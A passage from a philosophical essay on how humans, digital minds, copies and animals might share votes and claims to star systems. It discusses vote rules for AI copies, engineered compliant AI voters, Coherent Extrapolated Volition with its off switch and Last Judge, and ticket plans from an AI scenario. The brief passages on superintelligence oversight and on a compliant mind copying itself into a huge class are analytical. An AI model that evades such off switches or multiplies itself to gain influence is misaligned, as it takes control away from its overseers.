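Goldstein and Salib also suggest excluding AIs designed to obey a particular human. Such an AI would only repeat that person's vote, in effect letting them vote twice. If the rich adult's 100 digital minds were designed to obey him, the rule would exclude all of them and he would again have one vote in 15.

The rule would have to be extended to digital principals to cover Iris, and even then it would work only if her copies obeyed her. If they agree with her because they have the same values and memories, each copy decides for itself and keeps its vote. Anyone who wanted to get around the rule would therefore build minds that shared his opinions without taking instructions, and an inspector who examined one of them might find no sign of obedience.

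Some servants may also have interests of their own. An AI that always votes as its owner wishes might still suffer when he overworks it. Nobody would then be voting to protect it, since the owner could hardly claim to vote on its behalf. Removing its vote may be right, but the group would need to protect it in another way, perhaps with an independent proxy like the one the dogs need.

### Limits on making new voters

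The group could restrict the creation of new minds instead of changing what votes count for. Shulman and Bostrom mention that creators might have to post a bond large enough to support their offspring, or that governments might hand out a limited number of permits.

A bond would prevent people from creating minds they could not support, but it would do little to protect elections, because the rich adult could afford 100 bonds. Permits would work better, but they would have to be scarce. If each digital mind may make one copy, the digital minds rise from five to ten and have half the votes. If all ten then make one copy each, there are 20 digital minds with two thirds of the votes. The adults would lose control more slowly than they did to Iris, but they would still lose it unless their numbers grew as fast.

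To enforce the limits, Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor any computer that could house digital minds, including privately owned ones. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches a computer, reports whether it has found a crime and discards its other memories of the search. This might work within the solar system, but a distant settlement's votes would have been counted long before an inspector from Earth arrived.

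The group would also have to decide what to do with illegal copies. Deleting them would mean killing minds that had done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that people have less reason to make them. But that would again mean giving some minds less than a full vote.

### Compulsory disagreement

Goldstein and Salib suggest that anyone who creates AIs should have to vary the AIs' political outlooks at random. This would imitate human families, in which children do not reliably inherit their parents' views.

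If each of Iris's 100 copies is equally likely to take either side of a question, she no longer controls a bloc. But the copies' votes are then random, and the copies far outnumber the original 15 voters. If the original voters split ten to five, the copies would overturn that result about 31% of the time, even though none of the original voters had changed their minds.

Milder variation would not help much either. If each copy had a 60% chance of agreeing with Iris, she would win about three-quarters of the time even if all fourteen other original voters opposed her. Random variation could stop one voter from controlling thousands of others, but a sudden increase in the number of voters could still do harm.

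Requiring random variation among new minds may also be bad for those minds. Bostrom and Shulman say we should prefer to create minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population, since a society needs some chance of satisfying everyone. Random variation would produce some minds whose preferences do strongly conflict. A mind could end up hating the only society it could live in because an election law required the variation.

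### Rules that Iris cannot repeal

Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would need constitutional protection, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. They also argue that everyone should prefer such rules if buying votes is costly and uncertain and is likely to destroy the benefits of democracy. This is plausible before the copying begins, when even Iris might support a limit because another digital mind could start copying before she did.

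The timing matters because an ordinary constitution would not stop her afterwards. If amendments require three quarters of the votes, she needs 87 of 115, and her clan has 101. To stop her, the constitution would need a clause that defines who can vote on amendments and that the copies cannot change. This is a practical version of Whelan's regress, and the group can avoid it only by agreeing on its first electorate before anyone has a reason to enlarge it.

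The group could also limit what later votes can decide. Goldstein and Salib point to the American Bill of Rights, which puts some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking. If the first agreement guaranteed each of the 15 original members five star systems, Iris's clan could win at most the remaining 25. Her copies would live in her five systems or compete for the 25, and a member who lost every later vote would still have somewhere to live. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose reserving minimum fractions of the accessible resources for existing humans.

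Alternatively, the adults could govern 67 systems and the digital minds 33, with neither group voting on the other's affairs. Copying would then give Iris no power over the adults, but she would still control the four digital minds who shared a government with her. Those four have as much reason as the adults to want a rule against copying, and they would need one in their own territory.

### Whether the remedies discriminate

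Shulman and Bostrom take two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination holds that such beings have the same moral status however they came into existence.

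Equal moral status does not always require identical treatment. To test a rule for digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept it for humans who had the same abilities. They imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict this, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. If we would accept such a restriction for humans, similar limits on digital reproduction need not reflect prejudice against machines.

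Sharing votes passes the same test, since we would probably not let a human who duplicated herself 100 times have 101 votes. But the copies could complain that the rule punishes them for something Iris did. The law once denied inheritances to children born outside marriage, partly to discourage their parents, and most people now think this was unjust to the children. The rule is easier to defend on the grounds that new copies add no new opinions, but then it should stop applying to a copy that has become a different person.

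A limit on all digital votes is much harder to justify. Suppose Ana has her brain emulated, and the emulation thinks and feels exactly as she does. If Ana then dies, the limit may reduce the emulation's vote to a small fraction of hers, only because it runs on a computer. A fairer limit would apply to any group of recent duplicates, whether digital or biological. It would restrain Iris just as effectively and leave Ana's emulation with a full vote.

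Both principles allow digital servants to be denied the vote if the reason is their obedience rather than their hardware. But many humans vote as a spouse, priest or party leader tells them to, and no democracy takes away their votes for doing so. The difference might be that a human follower can change her mind, whereas a digital servant's designers may have made sure it can't. If that difference is what justifies the exclusion, a digital servant that could change its mind should keep its vote.

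A defender of human privilege might argue instead that communities can favour their own members, as states do when they help citizens more than foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this argument would not exclude digital minds who already work among us as administrators, advisers or assistants. Someone may have closer ties to a digital assistant she talks to every day than to a human stranger on another continent. Donaldson and Kymlicka would include dogs for a similar reason, that they share a society with us, and it is hard to see why this would not also apply to digital colleagues.

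### Voters designed to accept human privilege

Humans might avoid the problem by creating digital minds that want humans to keep their privileges. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a large majority of happy digital minds with this motivation could protect humans who had become a small minority. These minds would also help design later generations with the same motivation.

In the group of 15, the adults could make 100 digital minds that sincerely believe the adults should always control most of the star systems. A motion to that effect that might have passed by ten votes to five would then pass by 110 to five, with 96% of the vote. The result would look like overwhelming consent only because the adults had created most of the voters to hold that opinion.

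Shulman and Bostrom offer some defence of designing an AI's preferences. Most people accept that parents teach their children values but would be more worried if parents engineered those values into an embryo. Comparing an AI to an embryo may be misleading, because an AI has no natural character that its makers could leave alone. They have to give it some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences. An engineered child might also have other desires that conflict with the implanted ones, whereas designers might be able to avoid this conflict in a digital mind.

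Bradley and Saad are more doubtful. Emma does not start with suitable values, so OpenMind has to train them into her, and it deletes her belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. She cannot consent beforehand to the training that produces her consent, and her later consent is not properly informed because the training depends on deceiving her. They also discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, which joyfully dives into the Sun to collect data because its makers gave it that desire. If the data are trivial, the probe's enthusiasm does not make the project acceptable, and may show only that its makers failed to give it enough self-respect.

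Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, particularly when someone has engineered that consent. They worry that, because there is a market for compliance, an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until its copies form a huge exploited class. In an election, this class would vote to continue its own exploitation.

The defence is strongest when it concerns how the digital minds live. If they have good lives and people have to choose some values for them, creating minds that are fond of humans may well be permissible. The defence is much weaker as a reason to count their votes. The adults object to Iris because she produced 100 voters who were certain to agree with her. If the adults produce 100 voters who are certain to agree with them, they have done the same thing, and under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination they have no excuse for counting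 one set of votes and ignoring the other.

Goldstein and Salib's suggestion that creators might have to give new AIs basic liberal values is easier to accept. A mind that tolerates opposition and leaves office when it loses an election can still vote against the existing voters on every question about the resources of space. Schools try to teach children much the same habits. The group could therefore require new digital minds to respect elections while forbidding anyone to design their views on who should own what.

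It will sometimes be hard to tell a general habit from loyalty to the adults' titles, since "respect for property" could describe either. One safeguard would be to give each new mind some years to examine and change its values before it can vote. If most of the new minds still supported the adults' privileges after that, their support would count for more. The adults would have to accept the result even if most of the new minds no longer supported those privileges.

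## Whose wishes a superintelligence would carry out

The rules for counting Iris's copies all assume that somebody votes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) describes a way to decide without voting. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and would act on those wishes where they agreed.

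Programmers still face the boundary problem, since they must choose the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes the AI works out and combines. The AI can't settle this by consulting everyone, because it would first need to know who counts as "everyone".

### From what people ask for to what they would want

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. For harder questions, the AI would model a Fred who knew more, thought faster, was closer to the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further in the company of other people. It would do the same for everyone else in the base and look for what the resulting wishes had in common.

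An idealised wish has less influence if it is hard to predict, contradicts Fred's other wishes, or is so remote from his present thinking that nobody could easily explain it to him. Yudkowsky calls these spread, muddle and distance.

A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so the AI would not simply follow the majority. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example that the AI should prevent any AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would agree on that, but should not intervene in the choice of pizza toppings, because people would disagree.

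The procedure is meant only as a start. It could first produce a legislature, a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all, and it could also change the base. Partway through the 2004 text, Yudkowsky demotes his own rules about degrees of agreement, because a rule that requires compromise is hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He now thinks the scheme is too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence, and suggests that rivals could agree to carry it out with their second.

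### Why start with living humans

Yudkowsky's first reason is that the programmers' wishes deserve no more weight than anyone else's. He sees them as ordinary people with an absurd job.

Yudkowsky's second reason is that a narrower choice would give people a motive to fight over the AI. He asks what we would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. They would not listen if we told them to adopt our values, but we might persuade them to distrust their present opinions and include the whole world, since they would want an atheist programmer to do the same. He concludes that he should follow this advice himself.

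He also thinks that people alive today should make at least some of the key decisions. Future people may number in the trillions or more, but their values will grow out of ours.

An AI could instead carry out each individual's wishes separately. Yudkowsky objects that the programmers would then have to define "individual" correctly at the start, with no way to revise the definition. A collective could later choose to give everyone a private sphere, but separate individuals could not vote to become a collective. He would therefore start with the billions of people now alive and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

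It is unclear exactly who counts as "people now alive". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks about embryos, people with severe dementia and people in a permanent vegetative state, and whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient should get its own weight. He then lists larger groups: the dead, people not yet born, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. He mentions the option of starting with living adults and letting their idealised wishes decide whom to add. He thinks the borderline humans are few enough that it may not matter much which of them the programmers include. That seems right about embryos, but future people and digital minds could outnumber living adults many times over.

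In his later account, Yudkowsky discusses several of these groups. He leaves out the dead, although their wishes would probably be familiar to us. Someone like the physicist Leo Szilard cannot object to being left out, and the living can add him later if they think it fair. Yudkowsky includes young children and peoples who have never heard of AI, because they will live in the future that the AI shapes and it would be unkind to ignore them.

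### A rule that rivals could accept

Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her idealised wishes alone, and Bob wants it to follow his. Neither can give Carol a good reason to choose their wishes over the other's, unless she expects to agree with that person in the end. All three can accept a base that includes everyone. Yudkowsky compares Alice and Bob to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would both let an experiment settle it. He calls the inclusive base a Schelling point, an option that people can converge on because it stands out.

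One participant on the online forum LessWrong argued for giving every living human equal weight. He thought almost any reasonable weighting would be far better than a race to build the AI first, so he did not want to quibble over details. He argued that more complicated formulas would give rivals more to dispute, and that a simple rule would be easier to audit because an inspector could check whether the AI's instructions contained it.

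Another participant thought equal weights were too unlikely to be worth discussing. He expected a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to negotiate an improvised division. This objection is serious, because governments might find one weight per state just as obvious as the rule that stands out to forum members. The argument for equal weights also works only before anyone controls a superintelligence, since a company that already has one has much less need to offer its rivals equality.

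The agreement argument fits badly with some of Yudkowsky's own choices. He includes infants and uncontacted peoples, though they cannot start an arms race. His reasons are that they will be present in the future and that their relatives might take offence, but these also apply to the group's three dogs, whose owners might take offence too. The argument may support including the five digital minds more strongly than infants or dogs. If the digital minds help to run the project, they can build their own AI or refuse to work, so a base of only living humans would leave out some of the parties whose agreement the project needs.

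### Whether a narrow base corrects itself

Yudkowsky thinks the initial base can safely leave out animals, because idealised humans will add them if they deserve a place. If humans would not add them even after considering every argument, he says, then including them was not right.

Some errors would probably disappear this way. A person who neglects fish because she thinks they feel nothing would change her mind if she learned that they suffer. Animals may also need few defenders. Yudkowsky points out that few people would gain much from cruelty in a world of plenty, so a small minority with strong feelings should be able to prevent it.

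Dividing the stars is harder, because each of the group's 12 humans would get a smaller share if they admitted the five digital minds on equal terms. Better information would not remove this conflict of interest, and might even make the humans more aware of what they stood to lose.

Bostrom also warns that if the AI acts only where there is broad agreement, a few ungenerous people could block protection for animals or digital minds. Expanding the group whose wishes count would also need agreement, so this cautious rule favours those already in the group.

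The base could also shrink. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after idealisation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. In 2004 he called this a real possibility and declined to rule it out, because programmers who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world. Something the majority rejected could still be right. On his account of ethics, what a speaker means by "right" depends on her own idealised wishes, and he expects these to differ between people, so a vegan could be right in that sense and still be outvoted.

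The self-correction argument also supports almost any starting point. If we can trust idealised humans to add animals, we can trust idealised programmers to add the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky accepts this parallel and uses the agreement argument to explain why the programmers should not start with themselves.

### Every sentient being in the base

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that we would not accept a base made up only of men, or only of the chief executive of the winning AI company. Either might turn out to care about everyone else, but the risk to the people left out would be too great. Moret thinks animals and digital minds face the same risk under a human-only base, and proposes a "sentientist" base that includes every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

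Moret argues that the risk to non-humans is greater. People tend to care less about beings who are unlike them, and factory farming shows how much suffering they will cause for a small benefit. A civilisation that settled space could spread wild animals to other planets, run simulations full of suffering minds, or build AI systems out of parts that can suffer. Digital minds are easy to copy, wild populations can go on suffering without anyone maintaining them, and it may be hard to tell whether either is in pain. He therefore thinks that basing a superintelligence's goals on human wishes alone carries a non-negligible chance of suffering on an astronomical scale.

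At each moment, the AI would act on the idealised wishes of everyone who existed then, so future beings' wishes would count once they came into existence. Moret rejects the seemingly simpler rule of pleasing whoever will exist after the AI has acted, because the AI could satisfy it by creating vast numbers of minds that were easy to please. Under his rule, the wishes of existing beings would determine which new minds the AI creates, and those beings would know that the new minds will have influence later.

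This rule protects future victims only after they exist. A simulation full of suffering minds could begin, and the AI would then have to notice them, work out their wishes and stop the simulation. Moret thinks the AI almost certainly would, because hardly any wish is stronger than the wish to escape extreme pain. The rule also leaves open how much weight Iris's copies would get if she made them before anyone switched the AI on.

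### What a squirrel would want

Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's idealised wishes would look like, but replies that humans also lack the abilities needed to work out their own. In both cases the AI would upgrade a model of the mind rather than the mind itself. Every sentient being at least prefers pleasant experiences to painful ones, so the AI could start from that preference.

A squirrel's preferences do not determine which new concepts it should acquire. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a similar point about people by comparing a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders about the eventual state of a mathematical game. The scientist's question would mean nothing to the hunter-gatherer, but he could at least learn the scientist's concepts and tell us what he thought of them. To get a squirrel's opinion about property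 rights, the AI would have to give its model of the squirrel language, a sense of the distant future and some idea of fairness. Each of these choices could change the answer, so the result might depend more on the AI's designers than on the squirrel.

Yudkowsky has the same worry about human infants. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan for becoming an adult, because that plan comes from the child's genes and parents. An AI that idealised only what it found in the infant's mind might produce a very clever infant rather than an adult. This is partly why he wants other people's wishes to count, and the same reason could support relying on people who know a dog well to interpret what it wants.

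The idea of distance allows a compromise. Yudkowsky thinks that as wishes become more distant, their power to bring things about should fall much faster than their power to prevent them. A squirrel's idealised wish to own a galaxy would then count for very little, but its aversion to pain, which needs hardly any extrapolation, would count for a great deal. This keeps most of the protection Moret wants.

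Yudkowsky also fears that animals could outvote humans and choose a world in which they ruled over other suffering animals, and that the idealised wishes of a parasitic wasp might be stranger still. Moret answers that the victims would be in the base too, and would outweigh the predators. In an online reply to a critic, Moret adds that the AI would follow what the base's members would want after reflection, rather than what they want now. But Moret assumes that reflection would make a predator more considerate, and doesn't explain why it would work on a wasp as we hope it works on a person.

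Moret is less confident about putting his proposal into practice. An AI that cared about digital minds might create many of them and then fail to detect their suffering, which would be worse than never having created them. A programming error might reverse the AI's goal, so that it did the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. People who strongly preferred a human base might resist, and the resulting conflict could leave animals worse off than under the human base. For these reasons, he does not claim that anyone should adopt the sentientist version, all things considered.

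### The two bases and the hundred systems

At the start, a base limited to living humans contains the group's ten adults and two children. Moret's base adds the five digital minds and three dogs, for a total of 20. Under either base, the 1,000 future people have no weight when the AI makes its first decision.

Suppose the AI measures the strength of each member's idealised wish and acts only if total support is at least three times total opposition. This rule and the numbers below are invented, since Yudkowsky gives no formula.

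- Two humans strongly want to forbid cruelty to the dogs, with a strength of 8 each, and the other ten don't mind either way. Each dog's own wish has a strength of 10.
- Four humans want to reserve 20 systems for the digital minds, with a strength of 5 each. The other eight are mildly opposed, with a strength of 1 each. Each digital mind supports the plan with a strength of 8, and the dogs have no view.
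- Every human and digital mind wants the nearest system, with a strength of 5 each. Each of them therefore opposes giving it to Ana, except Ana herself.

| Proposal | Living humans only | All sentient members |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid cruelty to the dogs | 16 for, 0 against: the AI acts | 46 for, 0 against: the AI acts |
| Reserve 20 systems for the digital minds | 20 for, 8 against: the AI does nothing | 60 for, 8 against: the AI acts |
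| Give Ana the nearest system | 5 for, 55 against: the AI does nothing | 5 for, 80 against: the AI does nothing |

The dogs are safe under either base because nobody has to give up anything to keep them safe. The digital minds need to be in the base themselves, because their four human allies care much more than the eight opponents do, but not enough to reach the threshold. If the humans already control the power supply, doing nothing isn't neutral.

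The two bases differ more as the 1,000 future people are born. Under the human base, these people gain influence only if the first members' wishes give it to them. Under Moret's, they would soon outweigh the original 20, and the AI would have to keep revising the division to suit them. It could reassign an unused star system, but could not restore one whose fuel it had already spent.

### A voice without a ballot

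A member of the base has a voice in the thin sense that her extrapolated wishes count toward the decision. But the AI speaks for her by predicting what she would say, and she may never learn what it predicted. It does this for everyone, including competent adults who could have spoken for themselves.

Yudkowsky would not allow people to override one another's stated wishes in this way. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's answer should stand, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes over his protests. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a superintelligence because humans are bad at working out what others would want and enjoy interfering, while an AI that granted Fred a fatal wish would not be helping him. The exception depends on the AI being accurate, which Fred has no way to check. Fred also hasn't consented to the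 procedure, unless a prediction that he would consent is enough.

Nobody in the base can dismiss the AI if it misrepresents them. Before launch, the programmers may stop it but not adjust its answer: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He later suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing beyond the answer itself.

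His later account adds a check by the people who contributed to the project, in case most of humanity proves to be selfish. The AI would work out the contributors' combined wishes, weighted by how much each had contributed, and use them to approve or reject the result it had reached from everyone's wishes. After a rejection, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's idealised minds that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection, it would shut down. If Ana had paid for the AI and Ben had built it, they would together have a veto over the other ten humans. This creates a second electorate based on contribution, which somewhat undermines the claim that the builders deserve no extra weight.

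Yudkowsky says the procedure has no moral authority, and that he would feel no duty to change his opinions to match the AI's conclusions. He hopes it would be replaced by direct voting once people knew enough for their decisions to match their deeper wishes. Until then, Fred could disagree in public as much as he liked, but his disagreement would matter only as evidence about what a wiser Fred might want.

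### Members who receive nothing

Belonging to the base, the group whose wishes the AI considers, doesn't entitle anyone to a star. When all 17 humans and digital minds want the nearest star system for themselves, their wishes cancel out and the AI doesn't decide who gets it. They might still agree on a general rule, such as an equal split. If they don't, the star system will probably go to whoever reaches it first.

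Agreement could also leave a member of the base with nothing. Ben's idealised self might conclude that later generations need Ben's portion more than he does, and everyone else might agree. The AI would then give Ben no territory, even though it had counted his wishes fully. His portion could go to someone outside the base, such as a person born a century later.

A member could also lose everything through bargaining. One way to combine conflicting wishes is to imagine delegates negotiating on the members' behalf. In one version, if the talks fail, a lottery makes a random member dictator. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose one member in 100 would create a hell for everyone else, and the others consider that hell 100 times as bad as getting their own way is good. If getting their own way counts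 as 1 and having nothing counts as 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to each of them, so they would do better to give the sadist all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt them. In a base of 20, one such member could demand all 100 star systems if the others thought his hell more than 19 times as bad as getting their own way was good. Yudkowsky now agrees that nobody should bargain from this starting point. Another safeguard would be a guaranteed minimum for each member, like the one that would limit Iris's clan.

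## Plans that divide space into individual shares

Two plans would give a guaranteed portion of space directly to individuals. One is part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in July 2026. The other is a set of minimum shares from Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions*. Neither plan begins with a vote among the people who would receive the shares.

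### A ticket for everyone

*AI 2040* describes a future that its authors recommend but do not predict. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the project, report that its authors give something like this a 5–20% chance.

An epilogue and a supplement then describe how people divide the universe. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left this out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would balk at reading about auctions for galaxies.

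Everyone receives a claim to a share of space, which they can later sell. One reader called this claim a ticket and put it at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. One option is a waiting period before the first sale, though even this is admittedly somewhat paternalistic. Another is to release the resources in instalments, with 10% at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. The epilogue adds the idea of giving 10% to people who behaved altruistically.

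If each ticket were for a ten-billionth of the resources, giving one to every human likely to be alive at the time would use up roughly all of them. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, there are also billions of AIs that match top human experts, and their number doubles once or twice a year. If ten billion AIs held tickets on the same terms, each human's share would halve. After five more doublings of the AI population, all humans together would hold 3%. People born after the first distribution would have to wait for a later instalment, or inherit or buy from an existing ticket holder.

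Some rules bind all owners, however much they own. The universal rights in the epilogue forbid slavery and torture, and the authors expect that superintelligent AIs may have to work out exactly what this ban covers. One open question is whether a painful experience is permissible if a very good life requires it. Forethought found the idea of the nightwatchman in the supplement, where it has the narrower task of stopping colonies from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others.

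These rules barely cover people who grow up on someone else's property. One reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that settlers' dogmas would probably soften within a few centuries, and that the rules could include a right to leave. It is doubtful that dogmas would soften if an owner can tell an AI to keep the community faithful forever. A right to leave would help more, but a child born in a sect's galaxy may never learn that there is anywhere else to go.

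### Who signs for the world

In *Introducing Plan A*, the superintelligences plan humanity's future in space "in consultation with human governments". By then, other countries have joined the American and Chinese agreement, but only as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in return for access to AI and part of the wealth it produces. A farmer in Ghana might get as large a ticket as an American, even though her government would have had little influence over the terms. A Chinese citizen's government would have had a great deal of influence, but he can't vote it out of office.

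One reader asked why the delegates should negotiate a treaty now. If their AIs can settle what counts as torture, the AIs could presumably help with the rest of moral philosophy first. One author agreed that handing such problems to the AIs was basically right, but conceded that it may be very difficult to make AIs this good at philosophy. He said the epilogue gave details so that readers could picture a solution. Read this way, the tickets illustrate what wise advisers might recommend, and the authority to issue them would have to come from somewhere else.

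The AIs also protect the tickets. In the scenario, humans keep making ordinary policy, but the AIs get the final say over matters like nuclear weapons once they are reliably aligned. A ticket holder without a vote cannot replace the AIs, so she depends on how well they were built and on what their builders told them to protect.

A comment on *On Owning Galaxies* sets out three possibilities. If AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. If it pursues what is morally good, it might redistribute all wealth. Or it might follow its developer's specification as the company intended, which the commenter compares to how AI is aligned today. Property rights could survive in that third case, but they would depend on what the company wrote.

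### What a galaxy would cost

A critic on LessWrong rates the future in *AI 2040* as better than at least 95% of the outcomes that seem likely, but objects to its epilogue. People can exchange tickets for assets on Earth, so those who were rich when superintelligence arrived could buy up the galaxies of those who were poor. The epilogue presents the resulting underclass as tolerable because even its members would be rich by 2026 standards. The critic replies that poor people in rich countries still die because they lack housing or medicine.

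Another participant on the forum has estimated the price of a galaxy. The reachable universe holds about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, so an equal ticket for each of eight billion people would cover two and a half galaxies. If all the galaxies together were worth as much as everything people now own, about $500 trillion, each would cost $25,000. The participant's lower estimate is $250. If galaxies sold for much less, whoever held power 1,000 years later would probably call the auction unfair and reverse the sales. At these two prices, someone with a billion dollars could buy between 16,000 and 1.6 million tickets.

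People would have to be willing to sell at those prices. One reader doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. If every holder wanted at least $1 million, even $500 trillion would buy only 500 million tickets, or about 6% of them. People in the scenario also have less reason to sell quickly, because an AI-funded citizens' dividend reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035. People in the observer countries, who would get whatever the agreement gave them, might be less able to wait.

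The critic compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The ticket holders would be much richer than those Russians and would have AI advisers, so the comparison may overstate the risk that they would be forced to sell. It seems fairer as a warning that the first sellers would have little idea what they were giving up, because nobody has ever owned a galaxy.

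Buyers could also turn their purchases into political power. One reader of the criticism argued that the rich would use their wealth to get favourable laws, which would make them richer still. People who have both a ticket and a vote may therefore eventually weaken their vote by selling their ticket.

The prospect of permanent ownership could do harm well before anyone reaches another star. If money at a particular date will buy galaxies, people have a reason to make as much as they can before then, and to fight safety rules that slow them down. The supplement gives a similar warning that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will compete for position during the arrival of superintelligence instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. Equal tickets ought to avoid this, but letting people sell them freely partly brings the problem back. The reward for altruists is unlikely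 to help much, since people could fake altruism to qualify.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic accepts the plan's claim that large-scale redistribution will probably remain politically impossible, and therefore looks for rules that would prevent ownership from becoming concentrated. Another reader was more hopeful about redistribution, because people often defend inequality as a reward for work and talent, and that defence fails once AI does the work.

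One rule would make the shares inalienable, so that holders could not sell them, use them as collateral, or lease them for 1,000 years. The critic cites American precedents. People cannot sell their organs, sign over their Social Security benefits, or voluntarily sell themselves into slavery, and some trusts forbid beneficiaries to transfer their interest. Alaska has long experience with shares that holders may not freely sell.

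Making shares inalienable prevents some trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose Ben wants to stay on Earth and Ana wants to settle his ten star systems. The critic expects that most holders would find some use for their shares, even if they only mined them and sent the output home. Ben could then hire Ana to do the mining, giving each of them part of what they want. But if he hires her every year for the rest of his life and lets her keep nearly all the output, she effectively owns the systems. The rule would have to limit such contracts, and someone near the systems would have to check them.

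The plan would also need a rule for what happens to a share when its holder dies. If children inherit, an only child gets a whole share while each of five siblings gets a fifth, so inequality returns within a generation. If shares go back to a common pool, they could provide for people born later, but few would go back in a world where people no longer die of old age.

An inalienable share gives its holder some protection even if she has no vote, because she can't lose it through a bad bargain or a debt. She can still lose it if lawmakers repeal the rule, and nobody would have to pay her the market price, because shares that can't be sold have no market price.

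### Later rounds

The critic also proposes leaving most of space unassigned. The first distribution would cover everything within 1,000 light years of Earth and could reflect existing wealth if politics required it. Each later round would assign the next shell, 1,000 light years thick, through a competition or civic process that people would design at the time. The critic thinks this would let people correct mistakes between rounds.

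Almost everything would then be left for later. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years would allow about 16.5 million shells. A probe travelling near the speed of light needs roughly 1,000 years to cross each one, so one round per millennium would be a natural pace. By contrast, the paper's schedule would hand out 10% of everything on the first day and 20% within a century. For the group with 100 star systems, that means ten now, ten after 100 years and ten after 1,000, with 70 still unassigned.

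The first winners would still have a large advantage, because they could use their early resources to become more intelligent or more numerous before the next competition. The critic suggests an adjustment to keep later rounds fair, but gives no formula. A simple formula would subtract what a claimant already holds from what she can receive, though she might then hide her holdings or give them to friends.

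One reader objected that people could capture the later rounds by cloning themselves, as Iris could with any equal division. The critic would count all the clones as one claimant. This is like making copies share a vote, but for property, and it has the same problem when copies have become different people. The critic adds that forcing offspring who aren't clones to share their parent's aims would violate the universal rights.

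Cloning is the fastest way to do this, but ordinary reproduction would also work. A family that doubled every 25 years would grow from one person to about a trillion in a millennium, without violating anyone's rights. Any later round that divides resources equally per person will reward people for having more descendants. The group could avoid this by giving each family line an equal share, but members of a large family would then receive much less than members of a small one. Later rounds do include people not yet born, but they seem to require either a limit on reproduction or an argument for letting the fastest-growing families take most of space.

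### A quadrillionth each

Bostrom and Shulman's minimum shares are much simpler than tickets and auctions. One minimum would give each existing person a quadrillionth of the accessible resources. Another would set aside 10% for present humanity as a whole. The next table assumes a population of eight billion and uses Arbital's estimate that probes could reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. Its second row is a policy from an earlier paper by Bostrom and Shulman.

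| Reserved for existing humans | Part of the total | Equal portion for each person | Stars for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth for each person | 0.0008% | 1 quadrillionth | 400,000 |
| 0.01% for all humans | 0.01% | 12.5 quadrillionths | 5 million |
| 10% for present humanity | 10% | 1.25 in 100 billion | 5 billion |
| Everything | 100% | 12.5 in 100 billion | 50 billion |

The smallest of these portions would make its owner richer than anyone who has ever lived. Giving everyone that much would still leave 99.9992% of the total for other people and purposes, such as digital minds and later generations.

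The two minimums still allow great inequality among humans. After everyone has received a quadrillionth, one person could get nearly all the rest of humanity's 10% and own about 100 trillion times as much as anyone else. A minimum guards against having too little, but the complaint about *AI 2040* is mostly about the gap between the bottom and the top. Someone who thinks inequality is harmful in itself, or that it leads to domination, would also need a maximum.

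Nobody has authorised these minimums, and they include no procedure for adopting them. They describe features that a good outcome should have, so many procedures could achieve them, including a treaty, a vote or the orders of a well-meaning dictator. They are easier to accept in advance than a complete plan because people can agree on a minimum while still disagreeing about who should decide the rest.

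### Policies A, B and C

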